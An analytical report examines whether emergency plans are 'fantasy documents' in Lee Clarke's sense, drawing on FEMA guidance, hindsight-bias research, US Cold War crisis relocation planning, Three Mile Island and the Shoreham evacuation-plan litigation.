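# Emergency plans as fantasy documents and their record in real disasters

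## What an emergency plan promises and how to test the promise

An emergency plan, which many organizations call a contingency plan, is a document that sets out in advance who will do what, and with which resources, if a particular kind of emergency occurs. Cities keep such plans for floods, hospitals for power cuts, oil companies for spills and nuclear operators for reactor accidents. *A plan for (certain) failure* (Brown and Eriksson, 2008) described plans as a de facto requirement for most organizations, but noted that sceptics doubt they do much to guide anyone in a real emergency.

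In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for events that nobody had experience handling, such as rebuilding a society after nuclear war, evacuating everyone near a wrecked reactor, or collecting millions of gallons of oil from the sea. He called these plans fantasy documents because he believed they could not deliver what they promised and that their real use was to persuade people that experts had the danger under control. Scholars still disagree about how many emergency plans deserve the name. *Navigating collaborative governance* (2023), on emergency management in South Australia, mentions that some scholars suspect emergency plans are purely symbolic.

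Whether a particular plan was a fantasy is something an outsider can investigate. It helps to know first what a plan normally contains.

### The parts of a plan

*Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) is guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for the American states, tribes and localities that write emergency plans. Five of its elements matter most for judging whether a plan can work.

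Planning assumptions are the conditions a plan takes for granted, such as calm seas or two days' warning. FEMA tells planners to find out, for example, whether most residents own cars, because a town where most don't needs far more buses to evacuate. It also distinguishes deliberate plans, written over weeks or months in quiet times, from incident plans, written when an emergency is under way or looks imminent. In an incident plan, facts replace some or all of the assumptions. An assumption therefore stands in for a fact until the fact is known, and somebody has to notice if the assumption turns out to be wrong.

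A trigger is the observation or decision that puts the plan, or one branch of it, into effect. FEMA's example of branching is a hurricane that might run up a state's coast, turn inland up a large bay, or take a middle track and hit both. Planners write an option for each track, and a forecast, a river gauge reading or an official's signature can trigger one of them.

The plan also assigns roles, and FEMA wants it to be clear who is responsible for each major task. It lists the staff, vehicles, fuel and supplies available, along with whatever neighbouring places have agreed to lend. Exercises rehearse the plan, and range from a discussion round a table to a full deployment of people and equipment. FEMA recommends them as a way to find mistakes in the plan before an emergency.

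FEMA's list of common planning mistakes includes writing plans so long and detailed that responders never use them, and basing plans on inaccurate assumptions about threats or resources. FEMA also warns that plans are not scripts. Responders who abandon a procedure because the wind has changed may be doing what a good plan allows, so departing from a plan during a disaster does not prove that the plan was bad.

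### Two questions that need different evidence

The publisher's summary of *Mission Improbable* contains two claims in one sentence, that the plans have "no chance to succeed" and that they serve organizations and the public as symbols of control. These are easy to confuse, but whether a plan could have worked is a separate question from what it did for the organization that owned it.

The evidence on whether a plan could have worked is mostly physical, such as pumping rates, road capacities, staff rosters and weather records. An engineer could assess it without knowing anything about the politics. To learn what the plan did for its owner, a researcher needs documents that show who demanded the plan, who read it, what licence or vote followed, and what the company told its neighbours.

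A symbolic plan mainly affects what people believe, while an operational plan mainly affects what responders can do. One document can be both, and there is nothing wrong with a sound plan that also calms people. An unworkable plan may also be filed away and reassure nobody. Clarke's term "fantasy document" fully applies only when the plan could not have worked and was used mainly to convince somebody that it would.

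A plan can be a fantasy document without anyone having lied. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, credits it with showing that such plans come out of conflict among companies, regulators, courts and protesters, and are not simply invented by a powerful elite.

### Three kinds of failure

Some plans are unworkable as written because no crew could do what they describe in the time and with the means they list. Other plans are workable, but the owner never buys the equipment or trains the staff, or nobody carries out the steps during the emergency. And some plans suit a different emergency from the one that happens.

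Only unworkability fits Clarke's thesis directly. The other two are failures of management and of foresight, and each needs a different remedy. A city that let its pumps rust, for example, should repair them but can keep its plan.

All of these defects can be visible before a disaster. *Policy implementation challenges and the ritualization of public health emergency plans* reports on a review of 65 plans from urban communities in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, 27 of which were highly similar to one another. Their writers had copied general measures from equivalent plans and ignored the community's location, population and stocks of supplies. Of the 1,485 people who answered an accompanying questionnaire, 67.3% thought their community's plan unfeasible, though their opinions don't show whether the plans would work. But 59.7% of respondents also said that the plan received regular updates,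 which suggests that a recent date on the cover is poor evidence of a working plan.

*Emergency preparedness planning*, a study of two rural counties in Ohio, found the other failures. Staff at local organizations said their plans were out of date or unfamiliar to them, and some could not find theirs. Several added that the plans were useless during COVID-19 because the protocols mostly dealt with natural or short-term disasters, and a pandemic lasts much longer. One fire department employee recalled the reaction when the pandemic arrived: "what do we do, who do we call?"

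These categories are not always easy to separate. Suppose a company's plan lists ten skimming vessels that the company could afford but never buys. The plan is workable but lacks resources. If the company keeps showing the list to its regulator for fifteen years, the plan becomes hard to distinguish from a fantasy document, whatever its technical merits. The same is true of a plan that covers only a mild emergency because its writers had no answer to a severe one.

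### Five checks to make before a disaster

The five checks below are this report's own, but they grow out of contrasts Clarke draws between experience and guesswork, between a capability and an assurance, and between admitting limits and claiming control. Guillén points out that Clarke also reviews disasters that realistic planning made less severe, so he does not treat all planning as theatre.

1. Were the named people and equipment in place? A contractor's telephone number counts only if the contractor has agreed to come and is able to.
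2. Did the assumptions describe a bad day? The standard is a day as bad as the records and the known hazards give reason to expect. No plan can meet the worst day anyone can imagine.
3. Had the organization exercised the plan under such conditions, and then corrected the faults? An exercise in good weather mainly tests the telephones.
4. Did someone have both the authority and the incentive to trigger it? An official whose career would not survive a false alarm may have the authority and still wait too long.
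5. Did the writers admit what the plan could not do? Silence here misleads the people who rely on the plan, who might otherwise make arrangements of their own.

A plan can fail one of these tests and still save lives. Missing equipment is usually a sign of neglect, while a plan that depends on good weather may be unworkable or may be meant for a milder emergency.

We can apply the checks to an invented hospital whose plan promises 72 hours of emergency power. Running the essential equipment takes 300 litres of diesel an hour, or 21,600 litres in total. The plan works on paper because the tank holds 7,200 litres, enough for 24 hours, and a named supplier will start delivering the rest within 12 hours of a call.

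On an ordinary day, though, the tank contains 4,800 litres, enough for 16 hours. The supplier has signed a contract, but it owns two tankers and has made the same promise to nine other hospitals in the region. The planners assumed a local power cut and open roads, but a big storm would black out all ten hospitals at once and might also flood the road. The engineers run the generator for half an hour every month without connecting it to the wards, and nobody has ever rehearsed a fuel delivery.

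The plan also depends on someone cutting the load in time. Until someone switches off the laundry, the offices and the outpatient clinics, the generator burns 480 litres an hour, so 4,800 litres last only 10 hours. Even if the hospital calls the supplier at once, the tanker won't arrive until hour 12. For the fuel to last that long, someone has to cut the load within the first 6 hours and 40 minutes. The plan reserves that decision for a director who is asleep at home and will have to answer for the cancelled clinics. It includes no instructions for what to do if the tanker never comes.

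For a local power cut this is a decent plan, with four hours to spare if the director acts immediately. In a regional storm it cannot provide 72 hours of power, which someone could have discovered in an afternoon by measuring the fuel in the tank and checking the supplier's customer list. The hospital can fix the plan at little expense by keeping the tank full, letting the night engineer cut the load, and writing "24 hours, then move the patients", with a list of who goes first and where. The new plan would be much more useful, provided the hospital also arranges the ambulances.

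This arithmetic doesn't show what purpose the plan served for the hospital. The managers may have written 72 hours only because an inspector's form required it and they needed the licence renewed, or they may have believed the figure. Finding out would require reading the form and the correspondence and talking to the people involved.

### Why a bad outcome is not enough

If a storm cuts power to a hospital's wards, almost everyone will think its emergency plan was obviously hopeless, including people who read it the year before and saw nothing wrong. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they judge it to have been more likely than it seemed beforehand.

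*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003) is the classic demonstration that knowing an outcome makes it seem more likely. Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Being told that the Gurkas had won raised the estimate for a Gurka victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. A line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses seemed important to students who believed the British had won,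 and much less so to those who believed they had lost. Disaster inquiries run the same risk when they read old memos, because they can easily focus on the one warning that came true and overlook the dozens that did not.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects a decision about precautions. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river, at a cost of $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Some students acted as a planning committee deciding before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire. The rest heard nearly identical testimony as jurors after a flood, with instructions to judge by what the city had known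 at the time. Of these, 56.9% held the city liable for not hiring. The judge also warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events might have gone. This made no measurable difference, as 56.0% of them found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who heard no warning.

The sample was small, and a trial invites blame in a way that a committee meeting does not, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's result, with 890 participants, and two failures. But Kamin and Rachlinski also cite demonstrations among surgeons, other physicians and voters, so the evidence for the bias does not rest on one experiment, though its size in any given inquiry is unknown.

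Ignoring outcomes altogether would be an overcorrection. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, faults courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence of the quality of the decision before it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often good plans fail. If half of all plans are workable, unworkable plans fail 90% of the time, and a severe emergency makes even workable plans fail 60% of the time, then a failure raises the probability that the plan was unworkable from 50% to just 60%. In a mild emergency, where workable plans fail 10% of the time, a failure raises that probability to 90%. The failures that attract the most attention happen in great disasters, where even good plans often fail, so they may be the least informative about the plan.

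Good outcomes can also mislead. If the invented hospital has a three-hour power cut in June, its managers will report that the plan worked, even though the tank will still be a third empty.

The safeguard is to judge a plan on evidence from before the event, such as inventories, contracts, exercise reports, weather records and letters of objection. A failure is a good reason to look for this evidence. If it shows that the hospital had a full tank, a rehearsed delivery and an engineer with the authority to act, the hospital may have had a sound plan and been unlucky.

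## Plans for surviving nuclear war, 1950s to 1980s

The United States never had to carry out its plans for surviving a nuclear war, so none of the evidence about them comes from actual use. There is still plenty of evidence, because Congress kept asking whether the plans would work. Clarke, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, recalled that he was already studying these plans when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989.

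### Drills and shelters

American civil defence began with an act of 1950, a response to the first Soviet atomic test the year before. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study requested by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, summarises what followed. In the early 1950s planners expected radar to detect bombers several hours before they arrived, and they intended to evacuate the cities in that time. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb. Its blast reached too far for a short drive out of town to help, and its fallout could contaminate large, unpredictable areas. Long-range missiles then cut the warning time to less than any evacuation needed. According to the study, advances in weapons had made the earlier plans useless by the end of the decade.

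According to the U.S. Postal Service's *The Postal Service's Role in Civil Defense during the Cold War*, cities across the country held civil defense drills on the same day every year from 1954 to 1961, and in 1956 some 25,000 postal trucks carried decals marking them as emergency vehicles.

After the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Kennedy administration turned to fallout shelters. It wanted to stock suitable existing buildings, subsidize shelters in new ones and build more where they were lacking, but it obtained authority only for the first. Each person in a shelter would get 700 calories of crackers and a quart of water a day, and the empty water drums would serve as toilets. By January 1969 there were 160 million places, which the Department of Defense thought might save 18 to 30 million people, fewer than one for every five places. By 1977 much of the stored food was unfit to eat.

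### How crisis relocation would have worked

In the mid-1970s planners returned to evacuation. Under crisis relocation, people would leave cities for the countryside during the international crisis expected to precede an attack, instead of waiting for radar to detect one. In 1982 President Reagan confirmed crisis relocation as the main way of protecting the population, and FEMA proposed a seven-year civil defence plan costing $4.2 billion. The fullest description is in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examined federal programmes for Congress.

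FEMA assumed that three to seven days would pass between the evacuation order and the attack. It reasoned that Soviet leaders would presumably evacuate their own cities before attacking, to protect residents from American retaliation. This would take at least a week, and American officials would see it happening and begin their own evacuation.

About 145 million people, two-thirds of the population, lived in some 400 risk areas near missile fields, bomber bases, ports, factories and cities. They would move to nearby "host areas". The Texas Observer (1980) reported that planners in Texas usually allotted two evacuees to each host resident. Moving two-thirds of the country in with the remaining third would give roughly the same ratio nationally.

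Evacuees would need somewhere to sleep and, once fallout arrived, somewhere better protected. *Preliminary evaluation of crisis-relocation fallout-shelter options* allowed 40 square feet per person for ordinary living and 10 in a fallout shelter. Its hypothetical town of 5,000 would need 400,000 square feet of living space for evacuees and 150,000 square feet of shelter for evacuees and residents together. The study concluded that strengthening existing buildings could "in principle" provide adequate fallout shelter across most of the country, though it noted exceptions.

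FEMA planned to equip the shelters with seven days' food, water containers, medical supplies and ventilation kits. Time's *Dig a Hole* reported that the Department of Agriculture would allow each survivor a weekly ration that included six eggs and four pounds of cereal. It also reported that drivers in Washington with odd-numbered licence plates would wait until those with even-numbered plates had left.

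FEMA believed that with all this in place, up to 80% of the population might initially survive, compared with about 40% under existing arrangements. In a country of around 220 million, that is a difference of nearly 90 million people.

### Testing the assumptions

GAO said it had not evaluated the assumptions behind the programme. The Office of Technology Assessment had done so five years earlier and concluded that evacuation would save many lives if people had time to find or build shelter, and if the enemy hit the places they had left and did not target the places they had gone to.

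FEMA's weakest assumption was the warning time. A president might hesitate to order an evacuation until the Soviet Union had started one, leaving Americans less time than the Soviets. If the Soviet evacuation took seven days and the US government spent two days confirming it and two more deciding what to do, three days would be left, the bottom of FEMA's range. If the evacuation started too late and an attack caught people on the road, more of them might die than if they had stayed at home.

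The Office of Technology Assessment thought evacuation needed little planning in sparsely populated regions and was feasible, with special planning, in much of the Midwest and South. It said evacuation "may prove impossible" between Boston and Washington and between Sacramento and San Diego.

Houston's officials had reached the same conclusion about their city. John Caswell, the assistant director for civil defence there, told The Texas Observer that it would be "virtually impossible" to evacuate everyone in time, and pointed out that nearly 15% of the workforce already took two hours a day to cross town. The commuting figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at that pace the entire workforce could cross Houston in about 13 hours, and the plan allowed at least three days. But an evacuation would be harder than a commute, since workers would have to take their children and grandparents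 to a county 100 miles away, where they would all need food and shelter.

Planning for evacuees' food and medical supplies lagged behind planning for their evacuation. FEMA divided its planning into "initial" plans, which covered moving and receiving people, and "enhanced" plans, which usually covered shipping and distributing their food and medical supplies. GAO found that by the end of fiscal year 1983, planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 initial plans and none of the enhanced ones. States had tended to plan for small, easy places first, and FEMA had told them to give priority to areas around strategic bases. Only 5 of the 30 most populous risk areas, home to some 84 million people, had an initial plan.

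Stocking the shelters would cost $1.17 billion, or 63% of the population-protection part of the seven-year plan, but it received no money in fiscal year 1983. No one had reconciled the plans with one another, either. Virginia had designated counties to receive evacuees from Maryland and the District of Columbia with almost no coordination between the jurisdictions. Some state planners worried that the Department of Defense would restrict use of the interstate highways they were counting on.

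The 80% figure was therefore an estimate for a programme that did not exist, and it covered only initial survival. GAO noted that continued survival might depend on fallout protection, food, water and medicine, but nobody had funded or finished those parts of the programme.

### The mail after the attack

The Postal Service produced the most widely mocked plan of the period. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (2)* (1982) described a 16-chapter manual that called for bringing back retired mail carriers and screening packages for radioactivity. Survivors would fill out an emergency change-of-address card to have their mail forwarded and a safety notification card to tell relatives where they were. Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) reported further instructions to burn stamps to keep them out of enemy hands and to refuse money orders payable in the attacking country.

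Ralph Jusell, the postal service's civil defence coordinator, defended the plan at a House hearing. "Those that are left will get their mail," he said, according to Time's *Americana*. Guillén writes that members of Congress wondered who would be left to send letters, pay bills or open the mail.

The ridicule was a little unfair. Reuniting families is a problem after any evacuation, and postage-free cards are a cheap way to help. Every post office had received a carton of them in 1959, so the plan was better supplied than the shelter programme. The shelter biscuits had spoiled by about 1978, but the U.S. Postal Service kept the cards in stock until 2018.

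But the cards were useful only if a postal network survived to carry them. In a post-attack planning exercise described in Clinton St. Quarterly, weapons fell on only about a quarter of the country but still cut east-west transport and wiped out communications. The public would learn about the cards from a recorded message on surviving radio stations. GAO visited 11 of the 607 stations with full protection, and all 11 had deficiencies, such as inadequate fallout protection, food or fuel, that might stop them operating after an attack. The postal plan was reasonable for a war that spared most of the country, but it was close to useless for moving mail in the war FEMA was describing, with more than 4,000 warheads. In the manual, the cards' objectives were "essentially of a welfare or morale nature".

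### Refusals in America and Britain

Crisis relocation depended on local governments to run the buses, open the schools and direct the traffic. By June 1982, 39 communities out of several thousand jurisdictions had rejected key parts of the programme. GAO found that most local governments were willing to help planners gather information, but the refusals included some of the places where evacuation could have saved the most lives, such as New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Houston. In two of the four FEMA regions that GAO visited, state planners kept writing plans despite local opposition, although a city's plan had no operational value if its own government would not carry it out.

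Open refusal, as in Seattle, may have been less damaging than quiet neglect, because residents could at least know that their city had rejected the plan. Local officials who had accepted a plan did little to update it or work out procedures, and were more interested in floods and industrial accidents. FEMA had no effective way to monitor this.

Critics also objected on political grounds. Dissent's *The Lie of “Crisis Relocation”* treated the programme as part of a "provocative nuclear strategy", and supporters of a nuclear freeze thought that planning to survive a war made one more likely. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, hurt the administration's case by advising Americans to shelter in holes roofed with doors and a thick layer of earth. Time reported that he told an interviewer, "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around."

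The British government booklet *Protect and Survive*, which went on sale in May 1980, told households to stay at home and build a shelter by leaning doors against an inside wall and weighing them down with bags of earth. It also told them to keep two weeks' food and water. This policy was the opposite of crisis relocation. It required no transport and much less warning, which suited a small and crowded country, but people near a target would remain there.

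In September 1980 the British government ran an exercise called Square Leg, which simulated a nuclear attack on Britain. It planned a larger exercise, Hard Rock, for the autumn of 1982, but cancelled it that summer after many councils, mostly Labour-controlled, refused to take part. The refusals at least showed the government before a war that much of local government would not cooperate, which is one purpose of an exercise. In 1983 it made new regulations that required local authorities to plan and to join exercises, though these could not make councils believe in the plans.

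### The case for planning anyway

Sincere (1984), reviewing *The Counterfeit Ark*, a collection of essays attacking crisis relocation, called relocation "a sound concept" because the best way to avoid injury from a nuclear weapon is to be far away when it explodes. This reasoning is hard to dispute, and the plan did not need to achieve 80% survival to be worthwhile. A tenth of the improvement FEMA claimed would have saved nearly nine million lives, for about $19 per American over seven years. Evacuation also costs little until someone orders it. Critics who showed that many people would die even with relocation had not answered this argument.

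Other countries seemed to take the danger more seriously. Switzerland had been putting shelters under new homes since the 1960s. In the mid-1970s the U.S. Congress heard a claim that the Soviet Union spent over $1 billion a year on preparations for nuclear attack, while American federal spending ranged from $70 million to $200 million. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that Soviet civil defence, with a week to prepare, could hold casualties to "the low tens of millions". If only the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities, its leaders might feel freer to threaten war, and an American president might feel obliged to back down. FEMA argued that being able to match a Soviet evacuation would remove this advantage.

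The evidence for the Soviet advantage was mixed. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded in December 1978 that Soviet civil defence could do little to mitigate a major attack, because the United States could offset blast shelters by aiming more weapons at cities. An American evacuation might also have looked like preparation for a first strike, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that it could destabilize a crisis.

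Another difficulty with the deterrence argument is that an adversary has every reason to check the plans. The argument gives a plan a legitimate symbolic purpose, with the Soviet government as the audience, but Soviet officials could have learned how many large American cities had evacuation plans from GAO's report, which the public could order by mail, with the first five copies free.

Planners could more safely claim that some of the work was useful in peacetime. FEMA's *Protection in the Nuclear Age* (1985) listed evacuation, shelter, communications and medical supplies among the capabilities that any emergency requires. Clarke later called the affinity between natural disasters and nuclear war a fantasy, but a town that improved its sirens and radios for a war could use them in a flood. By 1985 FEMA was spending its civil defence money mainly on peacetime emergencies.

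### Judging a plan that nobody used

The absence of nuclear war is no evidence of whether crisis relocation would have worked, and little evidence of whether it deterred anyone. In 1984 the United States could not have relocated and fed the population of its major cities according to plan, because most of those cities had no plan and none had finished arrangements for food. Evacuation would probably have worked better around a missile base in a thinly populated state than around New York, so a single national verdict would be misleading.

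No inventory could show whether the warning would have come, so planners had to imagine the crisis. *Nuclear crisis of 1979*, a study written for civil defence planning, outlined a sequence of frightening events leading to an order to evacuate the cities. A plan will generally look workable in a scenario that allows time for it. Other parts of the programme could have been tested in peacetime, and GAO suggested that FEMA complete every element in a few representative areas to see whether the programme worked and what it cost. FEMA replied that it had proposed such projects in its 1984 budget.

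The case that crisis relocation met the first half of the definition of a fantasy document is strong for the big cities and weak for much of the rest of the country. Whether it met the second half is less clear, because a fantasy document has to persuade somebody. Senator Patrick Leahy told FEMA's director in 1982 that the plans would be "an illusion", as Clinton St. Quarterly reported, and he feared that the public would believe it. But the Office of Technology Assessment had already observed that although civil defence looked effective on paper, "no one at all" thought the country had an effective system. Congress gave FEMA 58% of the civil defence money it requested for 1983, which does not suggest that legislators were convinced.

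Congress repealed the civil defence act in 1994. Some European governments have since returned to civil defence planning, with more modest claims. In June 2025 Ralph Tiesler, head of Germany's civil protection agency, said that the country's 580 usable public shelters could hold about 480,000 people, roughly half of one percent of the population. He wanted to adapt tunnels, underground car parks and cellars to make room for a million, because new bunkers would take too long and cost too much. Norway's government proposed in January 2025 to require shelters in large new buildings again, and acknowledged that the country's existing shelters had room for less than half the population.

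## Evacuation plans for nuclear power stations after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' errors caused an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Two days later, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. According to Temple University, about 144,000 people left home, far more than he had advised to leave. Some families had left before he spoke, according to WHYY's *40 years later, the prospect of a Three Mile Island-related evacuation remains*.

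Residents who left during the Three Mile Island accident did so without an evacuation plan. The townships around the plant had no plans, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had not approved the state's plan. Officials considered evacuating nearly a third of a million people but never ordered it.

Emergency planners use the term "shadow evacuation" for people leaving without being told to. A plan that counts only the people under orders will underestimate the traffic, and cars from twelve miles away may block the road for people who live two miles from the reactor. The anti-nuclear group NIRS cites a 1984 article by Donald Zeigler and James Johnson to argue that a ten-mile plan is much too small because people will leave from well beyond that distance. But at Three Mile Island, Governor Thornburgh had been receiving conflicting reports all that morning,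 and clearer advice might have kept more people at home. The episode also suggests that families with cars can often evacuate themselves, given a few days, but schoolchildren and hospital patients can't.

### A plan as the price of a licence

After the accident, the federal government made off-site emergency planning a condition of an operating licence. The NRC had to find "reasonable assurance" that people within about ten miles of the reactor could and would be protected. FEMA reviewed the plan and graded an exercise of it. The NRC's licensing judges had to presume FEMA's factual findings correct unless someone rebutted them.

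Planners assumed that local governments would take part, because those governments control the police and the roads. This gave a county that opposed nuclear power considerable leverage. Its refusal could prevent a utility from operating a power station, whereas a city's refusal to join crisis relocation deprived FEMA only of that city's evacuation plan.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built such a station at Shoreham, in Suffolk County on Long Island. The island's road bridges and tunnels are all at its western end, so residents east of the plant would have to drive back past it to reach the mainland by road. Guillén adds that moving hundreds of thousands of people takes time even if they cooperate, and that emergency workers may go home to their families.

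The county concluded that no plan could protect its residents, and it refused to adopt or rehearse one. It asked the NRC to end the licensing case, a motion that LILCO (1983) opposed. New York State supported the county.

LILCO then wrote its own plan and set up the Local Emergency Response Organization (LERO) to carry it out. A filing in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission case describes LERO as mostly LILCO employees and contractors, with help from the Red Cross, the Coast Guard, and local bus and ambulance companies. LILCO was the first applicant for a reactor licence to take over this job because the state and local governments refused to do it.

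In a brief, LILCO called the plan a "transition" plan, meant to fill the gap until the authorities stepped in, and said that its staff would be subordinate to them in every respect. The company would not accept the governments' decision to keep the plant from opening by ensuring that nobody planned at all. It had a point, because a county that calls evacuation impossible and then declines to direct the traffic makes the evacuation more likely to fail.

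The county's refusal still left LILCO with a serious problem, because its employees, such as meter readers, had no power to close roads. In April 1985 a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing board decided many of the planning issues in LILCO's favour but ruled, as the commission's appeal board noted, that the company lacked legal authority to carry out important parts of the plan.

LILCO also had trouble keeping a radio station to broadcast its warnings. The first, WALK, withdrew. LILCO replaced it with WPLR, across the water in Connecticut, but that station's participation also became doubtful. The company then turned to the state's emergency broadcasting system, led by WCBS in New York City, and opponents objected that WCBS had not agreed to take part.

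### The exercise of February 1986

LILCO and the NRC scheduled an exercise for 13 February 1986, with NRC officials standing in for state and county officials. The county responded by making it a crime to play the part of a government official in such a test, according to *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a White House counsel's memorandum held by the Reagan Library. The exercise went ahead anyway, with LERO mobilizing more than 1,000 people and FEMA observing.

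The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988) details what went wrong. The exercise included two surprise roadblocks, one involving a gravel truck and the other a fuel truck. LERO's evacuation route coordinator did not tell superiors or colleagues about them and gave incomplete details to the staff who were supposed to check the roads. Many traffic posts stayed empty until well after the roads would have jammed, while LERO announced in its broadcasts that traffic guides were in place.

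In one message, LERO reported both that a very minor release of radiation had occurred and that a release was "not imminent". When a caller asked at 1:17 p.m. which areas should evacuate, staff answered with a list of zones, although LERO had extended its evacuation advice to the entire ten-mile zone by noon; LILCO blamed a problem with a copier.

In three places where sirens were assumed to have failed, drivers with loudspeakers needed 70 minutes or more to warn residents. In the slowest case, they had covered about half the area after 90 minutes. FEMA thought this was too slow but did not count it as a danger to public safety.

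The three judges ruled that the exercise had revealed "fundamental flaws", which barred a full licence until LILCO corrected them. LILCO had argued that a flaw was not fundamental if more training or new equipment would fix it. The judges disagreed, reasoning that how easily a flaw could be fixed made no difference if the public was unprotected.

The judges disagreed about whether the plan or the staff had failed. Two faulted the plan because it made field workers pass messages up and down a chain of command instead of talking to one another. Judge John Frye replied that the breakdowns had all occurred inside the operations centre, and that the response to the roadblocks was adequate once the centre had overcome those breakdowns. His reading seems more convincing, and it implies that LERO carried out a workable procedure badly. That is a reason to train people better, but weak evidence that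 nobody could ever have evacuated the area.

The 1985 board had dismissed fears of a large shadow evacuation because it expected people to follow clear instructions, but it added that "confused or conflicting information" could set one off on Long Island. LERO produced such information in the 1986 exercise. No residents moved during the exercise, so it could not show how many would have left.

### Whether the bus drivers would turn up

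If an accident happened during school hours, LILCO's plan depended on school bus drivers, many of whom would have had families nearby. Sociologists call the conflict between duties to job and family role conflict. Erikson addressed the problem in *Direct Testimony of Dr. Kai T. Erikson on Behalf of Suffolk County* and attached surveys of the drivers and of volunteer firemen.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (1988) sets out the evidence from both sides. In the county's 1982 survey, 69% of bus drivers said they would first make sure their families were safely out of the area, and 24% said they would report for work to drive the children. Among volunteer firemen, 55% said they would try to report quickly. A second survey of firemen in 1988, after the Chernobyl accident, suggested that fewer than a third could be relied on. The county's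 experts also cited older research on real disasters, including a 1952 article on four of them, in which most people who faced a conflict between duty and family chose family or friends.

LILCO's experts answered with later evidence. The sociologist Russell Dynes reviewed over 6,000 interviews collected by the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State and found no case in which an emergency organization was crippled because its staff failed to report. In his experience, too many people usually came. Other LILCO witnesses cited a study of fifty large, difficult evacuations, and knew of no emergency in which workers had abandoned their posts, except possibly some medical staff at Hiroshima. They also surveyed managers and drivers involved in 19 evacuations and found that no driver who had been notified refused to drive. Some drivers came late after helping their families, but never more than 10%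 of any group, and no evacuation ran short of drivers.

The county replied that Dynes's interviews had not been designed to study role conflict, that the people interviewed might have overstated how well they behaved, and that none of the emergencies involved radiation. It also pointed out that the LILCO witness who ran the survey of evacuations had rechecked answers only when they suggested that a worker had deserted, which would tend to remove desertions from the results.

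The licensing board gave more weight to what people had done than to what they said they would do. It was probably right to distrust the polls. Dennis Mileti, one of LILCO's witnesses, had asked people how they would react to an earthquake prediction, and found that they behaved quite differently when something close to one was issued. Long Islanders could have told pollsters that they wouldn't drive a bus for LILCO because they disliked the company. But the board also required the opponents to show at least some cases of emergency workers deserting in large numbers. This was hard to do for reactor accidents, because there had been so few. LILCO's own witnesses conceded that drivers might not come if they thought a radioactive plume was directly threatening their families.

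LILCO had meanwhile arranged for substitutes. It calculated that evacuating every school in one trip would take 509 drivers, made up of 301 regular school bus drivers and 208 of its own employees. It planned to train 613 employees, enough to provide a backup for each regular driver and 312 people for the other 208 buses. If a third of the regular drivers and trained employees had stayed away, there would still have been enough. If they had all behaved like the drivers in the county's survey, only about 75 of the 312 would have come at once, leaving more than 130 of those buses without a driver. The substitutes had families too, so the plan would work if LILCO's evidence was roughly right but fail if the county's was.

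In September 1988 the board found that the regular drivers were sufficient and the backups unnecessary. WITF's *Could a Three Mile Island related mass evacuation happen today* (2019) reported that the evacuation plans around Three Mile Island still relied on the expected number of bus drivers showing up.

### LILCO wins and the plant closes

The same September ruling removed what the board called the remaining litigation obstacles to a full operating licence. The board accepted the WCBS arrangement after LILCO presented measurements showing that the signal would reach the whole zone. The 1986 exercise was not an issue before the board.

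LILCO won on the question of legal authority, but its win did little to show whether the public would be safe. The NRC assumed that in a real accident the state and county would do their best to help, whatever they said beforehand. The licensing board tried to find out what they would actually do, but the state and county refused its orders to disclose evidence, so the board ruled against them as a penalty. The assumption was reasonable, since county police would be very unlikely to stand by during a reactor accident. But officials who had never rehearsed with LERO would have had to learn its plan during the emergency.

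Shoreham closed without entering commercial operation. LILCO had already won the argument about its emergency plan, so the closure is not evidence that the plan was unworkable. In a later case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that its staff need not study resumed operation as an alternative. LILCO, which by then wanted to amend the plant's security and emergency arrangements, opposed six petitions for a hearing.

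### Clarke and Perrow's interpretation

In "Prosaic Organizational Failure" (1996), Clarke and Perrow used Shoreham to argue that organizations write plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others. Such plans are based on little or no experience and are often wildly unrealistic. Clarke and Perrow thought these plans helped explain why organizations running dangerous technologies learn so little.

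The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow worked in 1986 as a consultant and witness for the Suffolk County Legislature, to help it oppose the plant, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Perrow, 2010). Because he had taken a side, the article deserves somewhat less weight, as does the testimony of LILCO's experts. But the NRC's staff, who often sided with LILCO, drew on Perrow's evidence when they observed that LERO drilled only periodically, whereas police and firefighters respond to emergencies together all the time. Individual LERO members received training once a year.

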